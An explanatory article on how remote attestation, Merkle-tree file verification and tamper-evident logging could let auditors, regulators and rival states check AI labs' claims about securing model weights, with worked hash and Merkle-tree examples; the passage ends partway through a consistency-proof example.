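# Remote Attestation and Tamper-Evident Logs as Evidence of AI Model Weight Security

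## What does an outsider want to know about a lab's weight security?

Remote attestation and tamper-evident logging are computer security techniques. With remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a report of the software loaded on the machine, and someone elsewhere can check that report. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint of it detect a later change or deletion. Researchers now propose applying both to AI developers, or "labs", which say they protect their most valuable files from theft, though outsiders can rarely check whether they do.

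### Weights, and why one copy is enough

Those files hold a model's weights. Training starts with a very large set of numbers that encode nothing useful and adjusts them repeatedly, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model's outputs are good. The finished numbers are the weights. For practical purposes they are the model, because anyone who loads them onto suitable chips, with a program to do the arithmetic, can run it.

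Training a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND and the starting point for several later works, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer that from the structure of the weights.

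Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data to a place outside its owner's control. A thief who exfiltrates a model's weights once has the whole model and can run it without the lab's usage limits or monitoring. The lab's own copy stays in place and keeps serving customers, so the lab won't notice anything missing. If there is any evidence, it is in traces of the copying, such as an entry in an access log or an unusual flow of data out of the building.

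A lab also cannot take back a stolen copy of its weights. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irretrievably. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Those leaks became known because the models appeared in public, but a government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

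Labs have other secrets, and some may be worth more than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with the techniques and know-how behind them. A stolen training method can improve every later model its new owner builds, but only if that owner has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". Weights are also at least as well suited to automatic record-keeping as any other AI secret, which helps to explain why proposals for machine-checkable evidence concentrate on them. Know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and someone can give away a good idea in one phone call. Weights are digital files, terabytes in size by RAND's estimate for GPT-4, and a lab can keep them on a small number of servers. Most people who use a model never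 need to read the file, so the lab can limit them to a restricted interface.

### Who is asking

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to verify what developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) claim about their safeguards. A company or ministry that builds on a model wants to know whether its supplier is sound, but usually lacks the staff to investigate. Insurers have little data for pricing the risk, and Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude AI-related harms altogether.

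Regulators have begun to address weight security in law. In the same authors' comparison of regulatory texts, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all cover information security in full. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch policy group, companies that sign the EU code take security measures that depend on a stated "Security Goal", including protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can request information and access to models. To enforce a duty to protect weights, a regulator needs a way to check whether a lab has met it.

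Rival states are the hardest outsiders to reassure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a government may refuse to restrain its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same. Securing its own models also does little to protect it if a badly secured model elsewhere would help terrorists build weapons. But an inspector from a rival state who gets close enough to examine how a lab protects its weights is someone the protection should keep out. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to check compliance without exposing models, data or code.

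Every outsider faces a milder form of that conflict, because a lab that published its full security arrangements would help its attackers. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret.

### RAND's five security levels

Labs and policymakers often describe how secure weights are, or should be, using a scale that RAND published in 2024. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should defeat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged.

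| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and professionals attacking at random | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
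| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definitions are worded less confidently at the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations listed for that level.

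RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures a system would need, based on interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of 38 attack vectors. The lists are cumulative. SL1 requires a log of access to sensitive assets. SL2 adds logging of every sensitive interaction and monitoring of copies of the weights across the lab's network. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the machine works on it. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

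RAND's scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March 2026, takes its name and the attacker it assumes from the scale's top level. The group behind the draft believes that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

It is harder to say how far short labs fall. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of labs' internal models, places frontier companies at roughly SL3. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal actors. These assessments do not quite fit together, since a lab at SL3 should be able to withstand a criminal syndicate. A reader with only public information has no good way to resolve the discrepancy.

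Even full access to a lab might not settle how secure its weights are. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split over the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND warns that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime. A security level is a prediction about how an attack of a certain size would end, but a machine can at most sign statements about its own condition and what it has recorded.

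### Five claims inside one

For an outsider, then, "our weights are secure" is too large a statement to check. It helps to break it into narrower ones:

1. **This code runs on this machine.** The software that handles the weights is the version the lab says it is, with no hidden change that copies them elsewhere.
2. **Only these people or programs used the weights.** This is a claim about a period of time, and it has to cover every setting in which the weights are in use. RAND lists five: training, research, internal deployment, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.
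3. **Nobody removed a record.** The history offered in support of the second claim is the whole history that the system recorded.
4. **No other copy exists.** Beyond the copies the lab has declared, there is no old backup, no researcher's duplicate and no file left behind on a retired server.
5. **Nobody took the weights.** No copy has reached anyone outside the lab's control.

The first three claims can all be true while the fifth is false. Suppose an authorised engineer exports the weights using an approved program, whose export function nobody thought to disable, and sends the file to a friend. The machine ran the right code, only permitted people touched the weights, and the log is complete, though it may record the theft as ordinary work. The fourth claim can also be false while the fifth is true, as when the lab forgets a backup that no thief ever finds. Such a backup still matters,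 because RAND treats extra, less secure copies as an independent route to theft, however well the lab defends the main store.

The claims are also listed roughly from easiest to hardest to verify. The first concerns one machine, which can in principle produce evidence about itself. The last two require showing that something does not exist or did not happen anywhere. Baker and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI treaties, where a verifier must check that a state's declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and separately check that it has no undeclared uses. For weights, much will depend on coverage, meaning the share of all copies, and of all routes to them, for which there is evidence. Perfect records from nine servers provide no evidence about a tenth that the lab never mentioned. Later sections examine which of the five claims an outsider can verify.

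### The thief and the misreporting lab

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security for the parties to such a check. The prover tries to show that its claim is true, and the verifier decides whether to believe it. They write about rules on large-scale computing and largely set aside the general cybersecurity of AI companies, but the terms apply easily to weight security. The prover is the lab, and the verifier may be an auditor, a regulator, a customer or a foreign state. Baker and colleagues say that provers try to prove their compliance "perhaps falsely", which affects what a verifier can accept as evidence.

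Most security engineering is meant to protect a lab from thieves, whether they are outside hackers or its own employees, and the lab wants to catch them. A verifier must also consider that the lab itself may misreport its security. The lab might claim controls that it never installed, or conceal a copy of the weights that it should have declared. It owns the building and the machines and employs the people who administer them, so it can do this without breaking in.

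Evidence that works well for catching a thief can be worthless for checking the lab itself. Suppose the servers that hold the weights send a record of every access to a separate logging machine, and a hacker who has broken into those servers can't get into the logging machine. The hacker can copy the weights but can't erase the record, so the log is excellent evidence for the lab's security team. But suppose the lab wants to hide that a contractor received a copy. Its administrators have the passwords to the logging machine, so they can delete the record, or they can configure the servers never to send it. In both cases, the auditor receives a log that looks complete.

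Brundage and colleagues also distinguish error from deception. Many audits rely on what the company tells the auditor, and these can catch honest mistakes. Only the highest of their four proposed assurance levels would rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider that level not yet feasible. A lab that discovers a theft has a motive to hide it from customers, investors and regulators, so the lab and the thief may both try to conceal it.

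### Four building blocks

The techniques that might constrain both parties rest on a few basic ideas.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A verifier who has the hash of an approved program can therefore recognise that program later without keeping a copy.

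An **encryption key** is a secret number used to scramble data and unscramble it. A 32-byte key can protect terabytes of weights, so a thief who already has the scrambled file needs to steal only 32 more bytes to read them.

A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that message. The signature does not show that the message is true, and it provides little assurance if the wrong party can use the private key.

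A **trusted execution environment** (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's own operator should not be able to read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, which should protect the data even if an attacker controls the operating system. The guide also repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". That claim deserves caution because Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips do not undertake to resist physical attacks, and a lab has physical access to the chips in its own building.

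## How does remote attestation show what a machine is running?

Remote attestation uses a root of trust, a chip component with a built-in secret key that the machine's ordinary software cannot read. The chip signs hashes of the software that the machine loaded as it started. If an auditor relied on the server's ordinary software to report what was running, anyone who had tampered with that software could also have changed the report. With attestation, the first of the five claims, that this code runs on this machine, depends on the chip and its manufacturer rather than on the lab's own account.

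### The parties to an attestation

The standard vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The document defines several roles, and the last column of the table applies them to a lab's weights.

| Role | Task | Who might fill it |
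|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | A server that loads the weights |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | An auditor's program |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The auditor, a regulator, or a service that holds a decryption key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | AMD, Intel or NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements an approved machine should show | The chip maker for firmware, the lab or an auditor for the lab's own software |

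One organisation can fill several of these roles. A company that only wants to catch hackers can safely fill most of them itself. An outsider who suspects the lab has to be more careful, because if the lab runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, a pass is no stronger evidence than the lab's own assurance.

### A random number and a running hash

SEV-SNP, a feature of some AMD server processors, turns a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that can share its physical hardware with others) into an enclave. Intel's counterpart is TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how a remote verifier checks an SEV-SNP machine.

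The verifier begins by sending a nonce, a fresh random number. AMD's report has a 64-byte field for such data, and the chip's signature covers that field. Without the nonce, a lab could save a good report, install different software and send the old report to anyone who asked.

By the time the nonce arrives, most of the measuring is over. A computer starts in stages: a small program in permanent memory starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), which starts everything else. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. On many machines the hashes go into a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it, by the rule

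```
new = H(old || H(event))
```

where H is the hash function, || joins two strings end to end, and the event is whatever the machine is measuring, such as a kernel file. Suppose that the register starts at 0, that A is the approved bootloader and that B is the approved kernel. The final value depends on what the machine measured and in what order:

```
A, then B:    H( H(0 || H(A)) || H(B) )
B, then A:    H( H(0 || H(B)) || H(A) )
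B alone:      H( 0 || H(B) )
```

Each line feeds different data into the outermost hash, so the three results differ. A verifier that checks for the first result will detect if the machine reversed the stages or skipped one.

A tampered bootloader cannot undo its own measurement, because the previous stage recorded its hash before it ran and it can only add to the register. To return the register to the approved value, it would have to find an event that makes H produce a chosen output, which nobody can do in practice. It could record the hash of a clean kernel and then start a different one, but the verifier would still reject the bootloader. These checks depend on the first stage, which nothing measures, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer about that stage.

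A verifier cannot tell from a register value alone what the machine measured, so the machine also sends an event log listing its measurements. The verifier applies the rule to each entry in order and checks whether the result matches the signed value. The log does not need its own signature because altering it would change the result.

AMD's version of the rule covers more than file contents. A separate processor on the chip loads the virtual machine's starting memory page by page, and at each step it hashes the previous result together with the page's content hash, address, type and permissions. Asad and colleagues note that loading the same code at a different address changes the final digest. The digest typically covers the firmware, the kernel, a small starting file system, the processor's initial state and the kernel command line (a short text of settings that the kernel reads as it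 starts), but not anything the machine loads afterwards.

### The signature and the checks

The AMD chip then signs a report of about one kilobyte, containing the launch digest, the nonce, the firmware versions and various settings. It derives the signing key from the firmware version and from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip at the factory, so each combination of chip and firmware version has its own key. AMD issues a certificate for the key, which is a signed statement identifying the chip that the key belongs to.

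Asad and colleagues set out what a careful verifier does with the report:

- **Certificate chain.** It follows the signatures from the chip's certificate up to AMD's root key. It should keep its own copy of that root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.
- **Revocation.** It consults AMD's list of withdrawn certificates.
- **Signature and nonce.** It confirms that the chip's key signed this report, and that the report contains the number it has just sent.
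- **Settings.** It rejects a machine in debug mode, or one whose firmware is older than a set minimum.
- **Reference value.** It compares the launch digest with the one it expects.

A valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, and only if nobody has extracted the chip's key, which researchers have done with one generation of chips. The verifier connects the report to particular software by comparing the report's measurement with a reference value.

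In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) describes a small experiment that ran the main checks on a software imitation of a TPM. One register held a digest standing in for an AI model. A good, fresh report passed. When he changed the model digest, the signature stayed valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. When he replayed the first report against a new nonce, the freshness check failed. The test shows that the logic works, but it is no evidence about real hardware or real model files, because Sokolov tested neither.

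The nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked for it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine may have generated the signed values long before, so a report signed this morning can describe a start-up from three weeks ago.

A verifier also needs to know that the machine it has checked is the one it is talking to. Otherwise a lab could forward the challenge to a compliant server and do the actual work on another. To prevent this, the enclave usually generates an encryption key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the signed report. Only the attested enclave can then read what the verifier encrypts with that key.

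### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a verifier's result to reach the relying party. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a service that runs language models in enclaves, and it includes a working example of each. The service protects customers' data, not specifically Cohere's weights, but the protocol is the same.

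On AMD machines, Cohere uses the background check. A proxy program in the customer's own environment sends the machine a nonce and receives the raw evidence. The proxy checks the processor's evidence itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. The verifier and relying party are on the same machine here, which RFC 9334 allows.

On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model. The enclave sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, an Intel-run service that issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. The customer's proxy checks the measurements, Intel's signature on the token, and whether the encryption key belongs to the attested enclave.

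A passport is more convenient and can reveal less. Raw evidence often shows which firmware a machine runs, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that this helps attackers looking for a weak version. A lab might reasonably prefer to show a regulator only a signed result, but the regulator then has to trust whoever issued it. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), in which the security firm CENSUS tested Intel and NVIDIA hardware on Google's cloud, counts the attestation service as an additional trust anchor and advises clients to check the measurements themselves. Intel offers proof that its service ran unmodified code inside Intel enclaves, but this gives little assurance to anyone who distrusts Intel.

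The background check looks safer when a lab might misreport, provided the outsider controls the verifier and has an independent reason to believe the reference values.

### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so a report on the central processor (CPU) leaves out the chips that hold the weights while the model runs. A GPU's report is also not enough on its own. Intel (2026) states in its documentation that a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment and relies on a CPU enclave to establish trust in the GPU and manage the flow of data.

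NVIDIA's GPUs produce their own attestation reports. NVIDIA has published few details of the process, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU. Each GPU combines a unique secret, fused into the chip, with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key. Five certificates link that key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier checks the certificates, asks an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked, and then requests the signed report, which has room for 64 measurements. The verifier compares these measurements with lists of expected values that NVIDIA publishes and signs.

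The GPU's report does not cover the kernel driver, a program on the CPU side that controls the GPU. The NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* discusses this gap. The driver negotiates the keys that encrypt all traffic between the two chips, and a tampered driver could leak them, so the measurement of the CPU's enclave has to include the driver.

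Intel's service can verify the CPU's TDX report itself, forward evidence on up to eight GPUs to NVIDIA, and return both results in one token. *C8s* (2026) describes a design for running groups of enclaves that does something similar with either AMD or Intel processors, treating the CPU as the anchor of trust.

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report don't prove that both chips are in the same machine. Suppose a lab has one server with an approved CPU enclave and an unprotected GPU, and a second server with a protected GPU. If the verifier only collects one report of each kind, the lab can submit the CPU report from the first server and the GPU report from the second. All the signatures are genuine, but the weights go to the first server, where the lab's staff can read the GPU's memory. Using the same nonce for both reports doesn't prevent this, because the lab can pass the nonce to the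 second server.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a related "mix-and-match" attack on evidence from CPU enclaves and TPMs. Its proposed defence ties all the evidence to one physical chassis.

One way to attest a GPU is to have the measured software in the CPU enclave collect the GPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud platform that rents machines from anonymous owners and so has to guard against cheating. Software in the enclave puts the GPU report into the data field of the TDX report, so the CPU's signature covers both. The platform repeats the exchange about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time.

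When the driver and the GPU first connect, they start a session by agreeing on a shared secret, from which they derive all their encryption keys. The GPU report is useful only if it describes the GPU at the other end of that session. A report from before a restart would not cover a GPU that someone had since swapped in.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a common format for combined attestation results. In their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) expect a relying party to release secrets only if every component passes and all of them are bound together. One field records whether the components are provably bound, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so an auditor should treat its absence as a warning.

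The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links. This assumption doesn't suit very large models, which developers split across several GPUs. The hardware already supports more than the draft format assumes. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight GPUs with those links encrypted. Confidential mode slowed well-configured inference by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

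### Getting the weights into the measurement

Model weights are far too big to include in what the chip measures at launch. The machine reads them from disk after it has started, when the launch digest is already final. Sokolov notes that measuring the model takes extra engineering, which not all deployments have done.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, has published one solution, which puts a hash of the weights into the launch measurement, along with code that blocks reads of any data that does not match the hash.

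The hash comes from a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a large file into one short value and still allows checks on small parts of it. Tinfoil cuts the file into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats the grouping until a single 32-byte root hash remains. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks and needs four levels of grouping. Storing a 32-byte hash for every 4,096-byte block adds 1/128 to the file's size, in line with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured.

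Tinfoil writes the root hash into the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. When the model server reads a block of weights, a standard part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block, follows the hash tree up to the root and compares the result with the measured value. If they differ, the read fails. A lab that put different weights on the disk could not load them, and if it changed the root hash to match, the launch measurement would change. In Tinfoil's tests, the checks made loading from a fast disk about 80% slower, but they don't slow the model once the weights are in GPU memory.

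If the model is public, anyone can download it, compute the root hash and compare it with the attested one. If the model is secret, outsiders can see that the root hash is the same in March as in January, so they know the lab has not switched files, but they cannot tell what the file contains. Someone with access to the weights, such as an auditor, would have to confirm that the hash belongs to the model the lab says it does.

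A hash also doesn't show where copies of a file are, because it depends only on the contents. The original, a forgotten backup and a thief's copy all have the same hash. Proving that a server loaded the right weights therefore doesn't support the fourth claim, that no other copy exists. Searching other machines for the hash would help only against careless copying, because changing one number among billions changes the hash and leaves a model that works just as well. The Tinfoil method also protects the weights only from alteration, so keeping them secret requires encryption as well.

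### Tracing a measurement to code that someone has read

A launch digest is a 48-byte string, and nobody can tell from it alone whether the software it identifies is safe. It helps an outsider judge that only if someone they trust has examined the source code and can show that the code produces this digest.

Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files. Asad and colleagues list the usual causes: a compiler whose output varies between runs, a software library without a fixed version, or a timestamp inside the program. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets a byte-for-byte identical file and can calculate the expected digest themselves.

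Cohere says the software in its enclaves is open source and reproducible, and it publishes the expected measurements in signed releases. For its AMD machines, the customer's proxy installs a release only after checking a signature that ties the release to a public log. A customer can also rebuild the software and compare its measurements with the published ones.

Frontier labs are unlikely to publish the code that serves their best models, but reproducible builds don't require publication. An auditor could read the source in confidence, compile it on a separate machine and sign the resulting digest as a reference value. Other outsiders would then rely on the auditor's judgement of the code. The process would probably be laborious, since every software update changes the digest and someone would have to review the new code.

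AMD lets the verifier accept any software signed with a particular key, without knowing each digest in advance. This suits frequent updates, but if the lab holds the signing key, it can approve any software it likes.

The lab also cannot open some of the measured code to outsiders. When CENSUS tried to reproduce the measurements of an Intel enclave on Google's cloud, it predicted one register's value exactly. It could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware with a Google tool, but part of the firmware's source remained hidden. It did not try to predict another register, whose value varies with events during start-up. GPUs are even more opaque. According to Gu and colleagues, most of the components behind NVIDIA's confidential mode are closed. A match with NVIDIA's published values shows that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA intended, but outsiders must rely on NVIDIA's account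 of what that firmware does.

### What a valid report leaves open

AMD's launch digest doesn't change while the virtual machine runs, so if an attacker breaks in through a software flaw an hour after start-up, the next report will contain the same digest as the last. Frequent re-attestation, as on the platform that Patidar and colleagues describe, can detect a machine that has restarted with different software or left confidential mode, but it won't necessarily detect an intruder in memory. Intel's enclaves have registers that can record further measurements at run time, but software inside the enclave has to supply them.

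A measurement identifies the software a machine is running but doesn't show whether that software has faults. Asad and colleagues observe that a program with a hidden back door will attest correctly, with no sign of the back door. Similarly, in the earlier case of theft through an approved program's export function, the server would pass every check described here both before and after the theft.

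Remote attestation doesn't reveal machines that never report. Under RFC 9334, a relying party treats a machine as untrustworthy until it has seen a satisfactory attestation result. This works well when the machine needs something from the relying party, such as network access. A spare server with an unencrypted copy of the weights needs nothing from an auditor, so it can run the model for years without attesting to anyone.

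Attestation can help an auditor count the machines that report, because AMD's standard reports include an identifier unique to each chip. Some cloud providers use an alternative signing key, and reports signed with it omit the identifier. In either case, the count covers only the machines that reported, so the auditor needs another source for the total number.

A lab can store the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a prototype that does this for an AI model in the cloud. A server that skipped or failed attestation would not get the key, so it could hold the encrypted file but could not run the model. An unencrypted copy made before the lab adopted the scheme would still work on any suitable machine.

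## How can a log be kept so that its keeper cannot quietly change it?

Whoever runs an ordinary log can edit it without leaving a trace, as the lab could in the earlier example of the contractor's copy. Intruders also know this, and Ma and Tsudik write in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first.

A digital signature on each entry stops an outsider from forging entries, but it does not stop a lab from misreporting its own security. The lab holds the signing key, so it can replace an entry with a false one and sign that too. Any solution has to make the lab commit to its records in a way it cannot later undo.

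### Chaining each entry to the one before

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to prove when someone had written a document, even if the company issuing the time stamps was dishonest. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a page later. Their digital version links each time stamp to the previous one. Each certificate contains a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, a hash of the client's document and a hash that depends on all the earlier certificates.

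Reduced to its core, this is a hash chain. If X<sub>i</sub> is entry number i and C<sub>i</sub> is the fingerprint of the log up to that entry, then

```
C_i = H( C_(i-1) || X_i )
```

Suppose a lab changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000 entries. This changes C<sub>500</sub> and every later value up to C<sub>1000</sub>. Anyone who kept the original C<sub>1000</sub> can recompute the chain from the altered entries and find that the final value no longer matches. The TPM register described earlier works in much the same way, with the stages of a computer's start-up in place of log entries.

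If nobody outside the lab kept a value from the chain, the lab can recompute it from entry 500 onwards, and the new version will look as valid as the old one. Haber and Stornetta recognised this problem, writing that the only remaining way to cheat their scheme was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. To defend against this, they had clients keep their own certificates, so a challenger could contact the next client in the sequence, and then the one after.

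A lab's access log has no such independent clients, because nearly every entry comes from the lab's own machines. The lab therefore has to share some fingerprint of the log with outsiders. *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) describes a later variant in which the service combines all the requests from one interval, hashes the result together with the previous interval's hash, and publishes the new hash somewhere durable, such as the *New York Times*. If the service later changed an old interval, its hash would no longer match the one printed in newspapers that readers already own. A lab could publish a 32-byte hash each day without revealing who had used its weights.

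### Destroying old keys

Suppose a hacker takes over the logging machine before it has sent its latest entries anywhere. Forward security helps here, because it means that an intruder who obtains today's key still cannot forge yesterday's entries. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes a way to achieve it that takes little computation.

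The logging machine shares a secret starting key, A<sub>0</sub>, with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with the same key can produce or check. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, the machine takes three steps for entry j:

```
Y_j     = H( Y_(j-1) || entry_j )     extend the hash chain
Z_j     = MAC( A_j , Y_j )            tag it with the current key
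A_(j+1) = H( A_j )                    make the next key, then erase A_j
```

An intruder who breaks in after entry 700 finds only the key for entry 701. The hash cannot be reversed, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or put valid tags on altered versions of the earlier entries. The trusted machine still has A<sub>0</sub>, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine records. Cryptography also cannot stop an attacker from deleting entries, but it can ensure that the trusted machine detects the deletion the next time the two machines communicate. To prevent deletion, they suggest write-once disks or a paper printout. They add that a machine with a fast and reliable connection doesn't need their method, since it can send each entry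 to the trusted machine immediately. Most data centres have such a connection, so for a lab the method is probably most useful as a fallback for when the connection fails.

Ma and Tsudik found a further weakness, which they call delayed detection. An inspector may want to read the log before the trusted machine has received it, and in Schneier and Kelsey's protocol the inspector asks the trusted machine to check only the last tag. An intruder who broke in at entry 700 can rewrite entries 650 to 699, recompute the chain, and put correct tags on everything from 700 onwards. The rewritten entries have the wrong tags, but the last tag is valid, so the inspector accepts the log. The trusted machine detects the change only when it receives the full log and checks every tag. Ma and Tsudik propose folding all the tags into a single running tag and erasing the individual ones, so that any change to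 an earlier entry makes the whole log fail verification.

These designs protect much better against a thief than against the lab. Schneier and Kelsey list a computer whose operator wants to "rewrite history" among the possible uses, but their method works only if the machine really erases its old keys. A lab that controls the machine from the first entry can save a copy of A<sub>0</sub>, compute every later key from it, and produce a completely new log with valid tags. Only a fingerprint that the lab had already given to someone else would expose it.

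### A tree of eight entries

An outsider who holds such a fingerprint will want to check it often, but each check of a hash chain can require a lot of data. To prove that entry 500 belongs to a chain of 1,000 entries, the lab has to supply data for every entry from there to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the log's keeper was completely untrustworthy and designed a log with far smaller proofs. In a log of 80 million events, they could prove that a randomly chosen event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

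Their log is a Merkle tree, the structure that Tinfoil uses for files of weights, but this tree grows as new entries arrive. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify a close relative of it. Each entry's hash is a leaf, and the keeper combines hashes two at a time, where Tinfoil combines 128:

```
leaf   = H( 0x00 || entry )
parent = H( 0x01 || left || right )
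```

The different prefixes, 0x00 and 0x01, prevent anyone from passing off a parent as an entry.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the following example uses a toy version with two-digit values. A parent is the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right. Suppose that a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, with these leaf hashes:

```
h0=12  h1=47  h2=85  h3=31  h4=66  h5=09  h6=51  h7=74

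h01   = 3×12 + 7×47 = 365  ->  65
h23   = 3×85 + 7×31 = 472  ->  72
h45   = 3×66 + 7×09 = 261  ->  61
h67   = 3×51 + 7×74 = 671  ->  71

h0123 = 3×65 + 7×72 = 699  ->  99
h4567 = 3×61 + 7×71 = 680  ->  80

root  = 3×99 + 7×80 = 857  ->  57
```

The lab signs a short statement, called the **log head**, that gives the root (57), the number of entries and the time. If the lab later altered entry 2 so that its leaf hash became 86, the three values above it would become 75, 20 and 20, and the root would no longer match the signed 57.

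An **inclusion proof** shows that one entry is in the log. Suppose that an auditor has the log head and a copy of entry 2. She hashes the entry herself and gets 85. The lab sends her three numbers: 31 (h3), 65 (h01) and 80 (h4567). She then works up the tree:

```
85 with 31:  3×85 + 7×31 = 472  ->  72
65 with 72:  3×65 + 7×72 = 699  ->  99
99 with 80:  3×99 + 7×80 = 857  ->  57
```

The result matches the signed root, so entry 2 is in the log. The auditor did not need to read the other seven entries.

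A **consistency proof** shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose that the auditor kept the log head from the time when the log had only six entries. The root was then h0123 combined with h45, or 3×99 + 7×61 = 724, which gives 24. To show that the log of eight extends the log of six, the lab sends 99 (h0123), 61 (h45) and 71 (h67). The auditor uses them to compute both roots:

```
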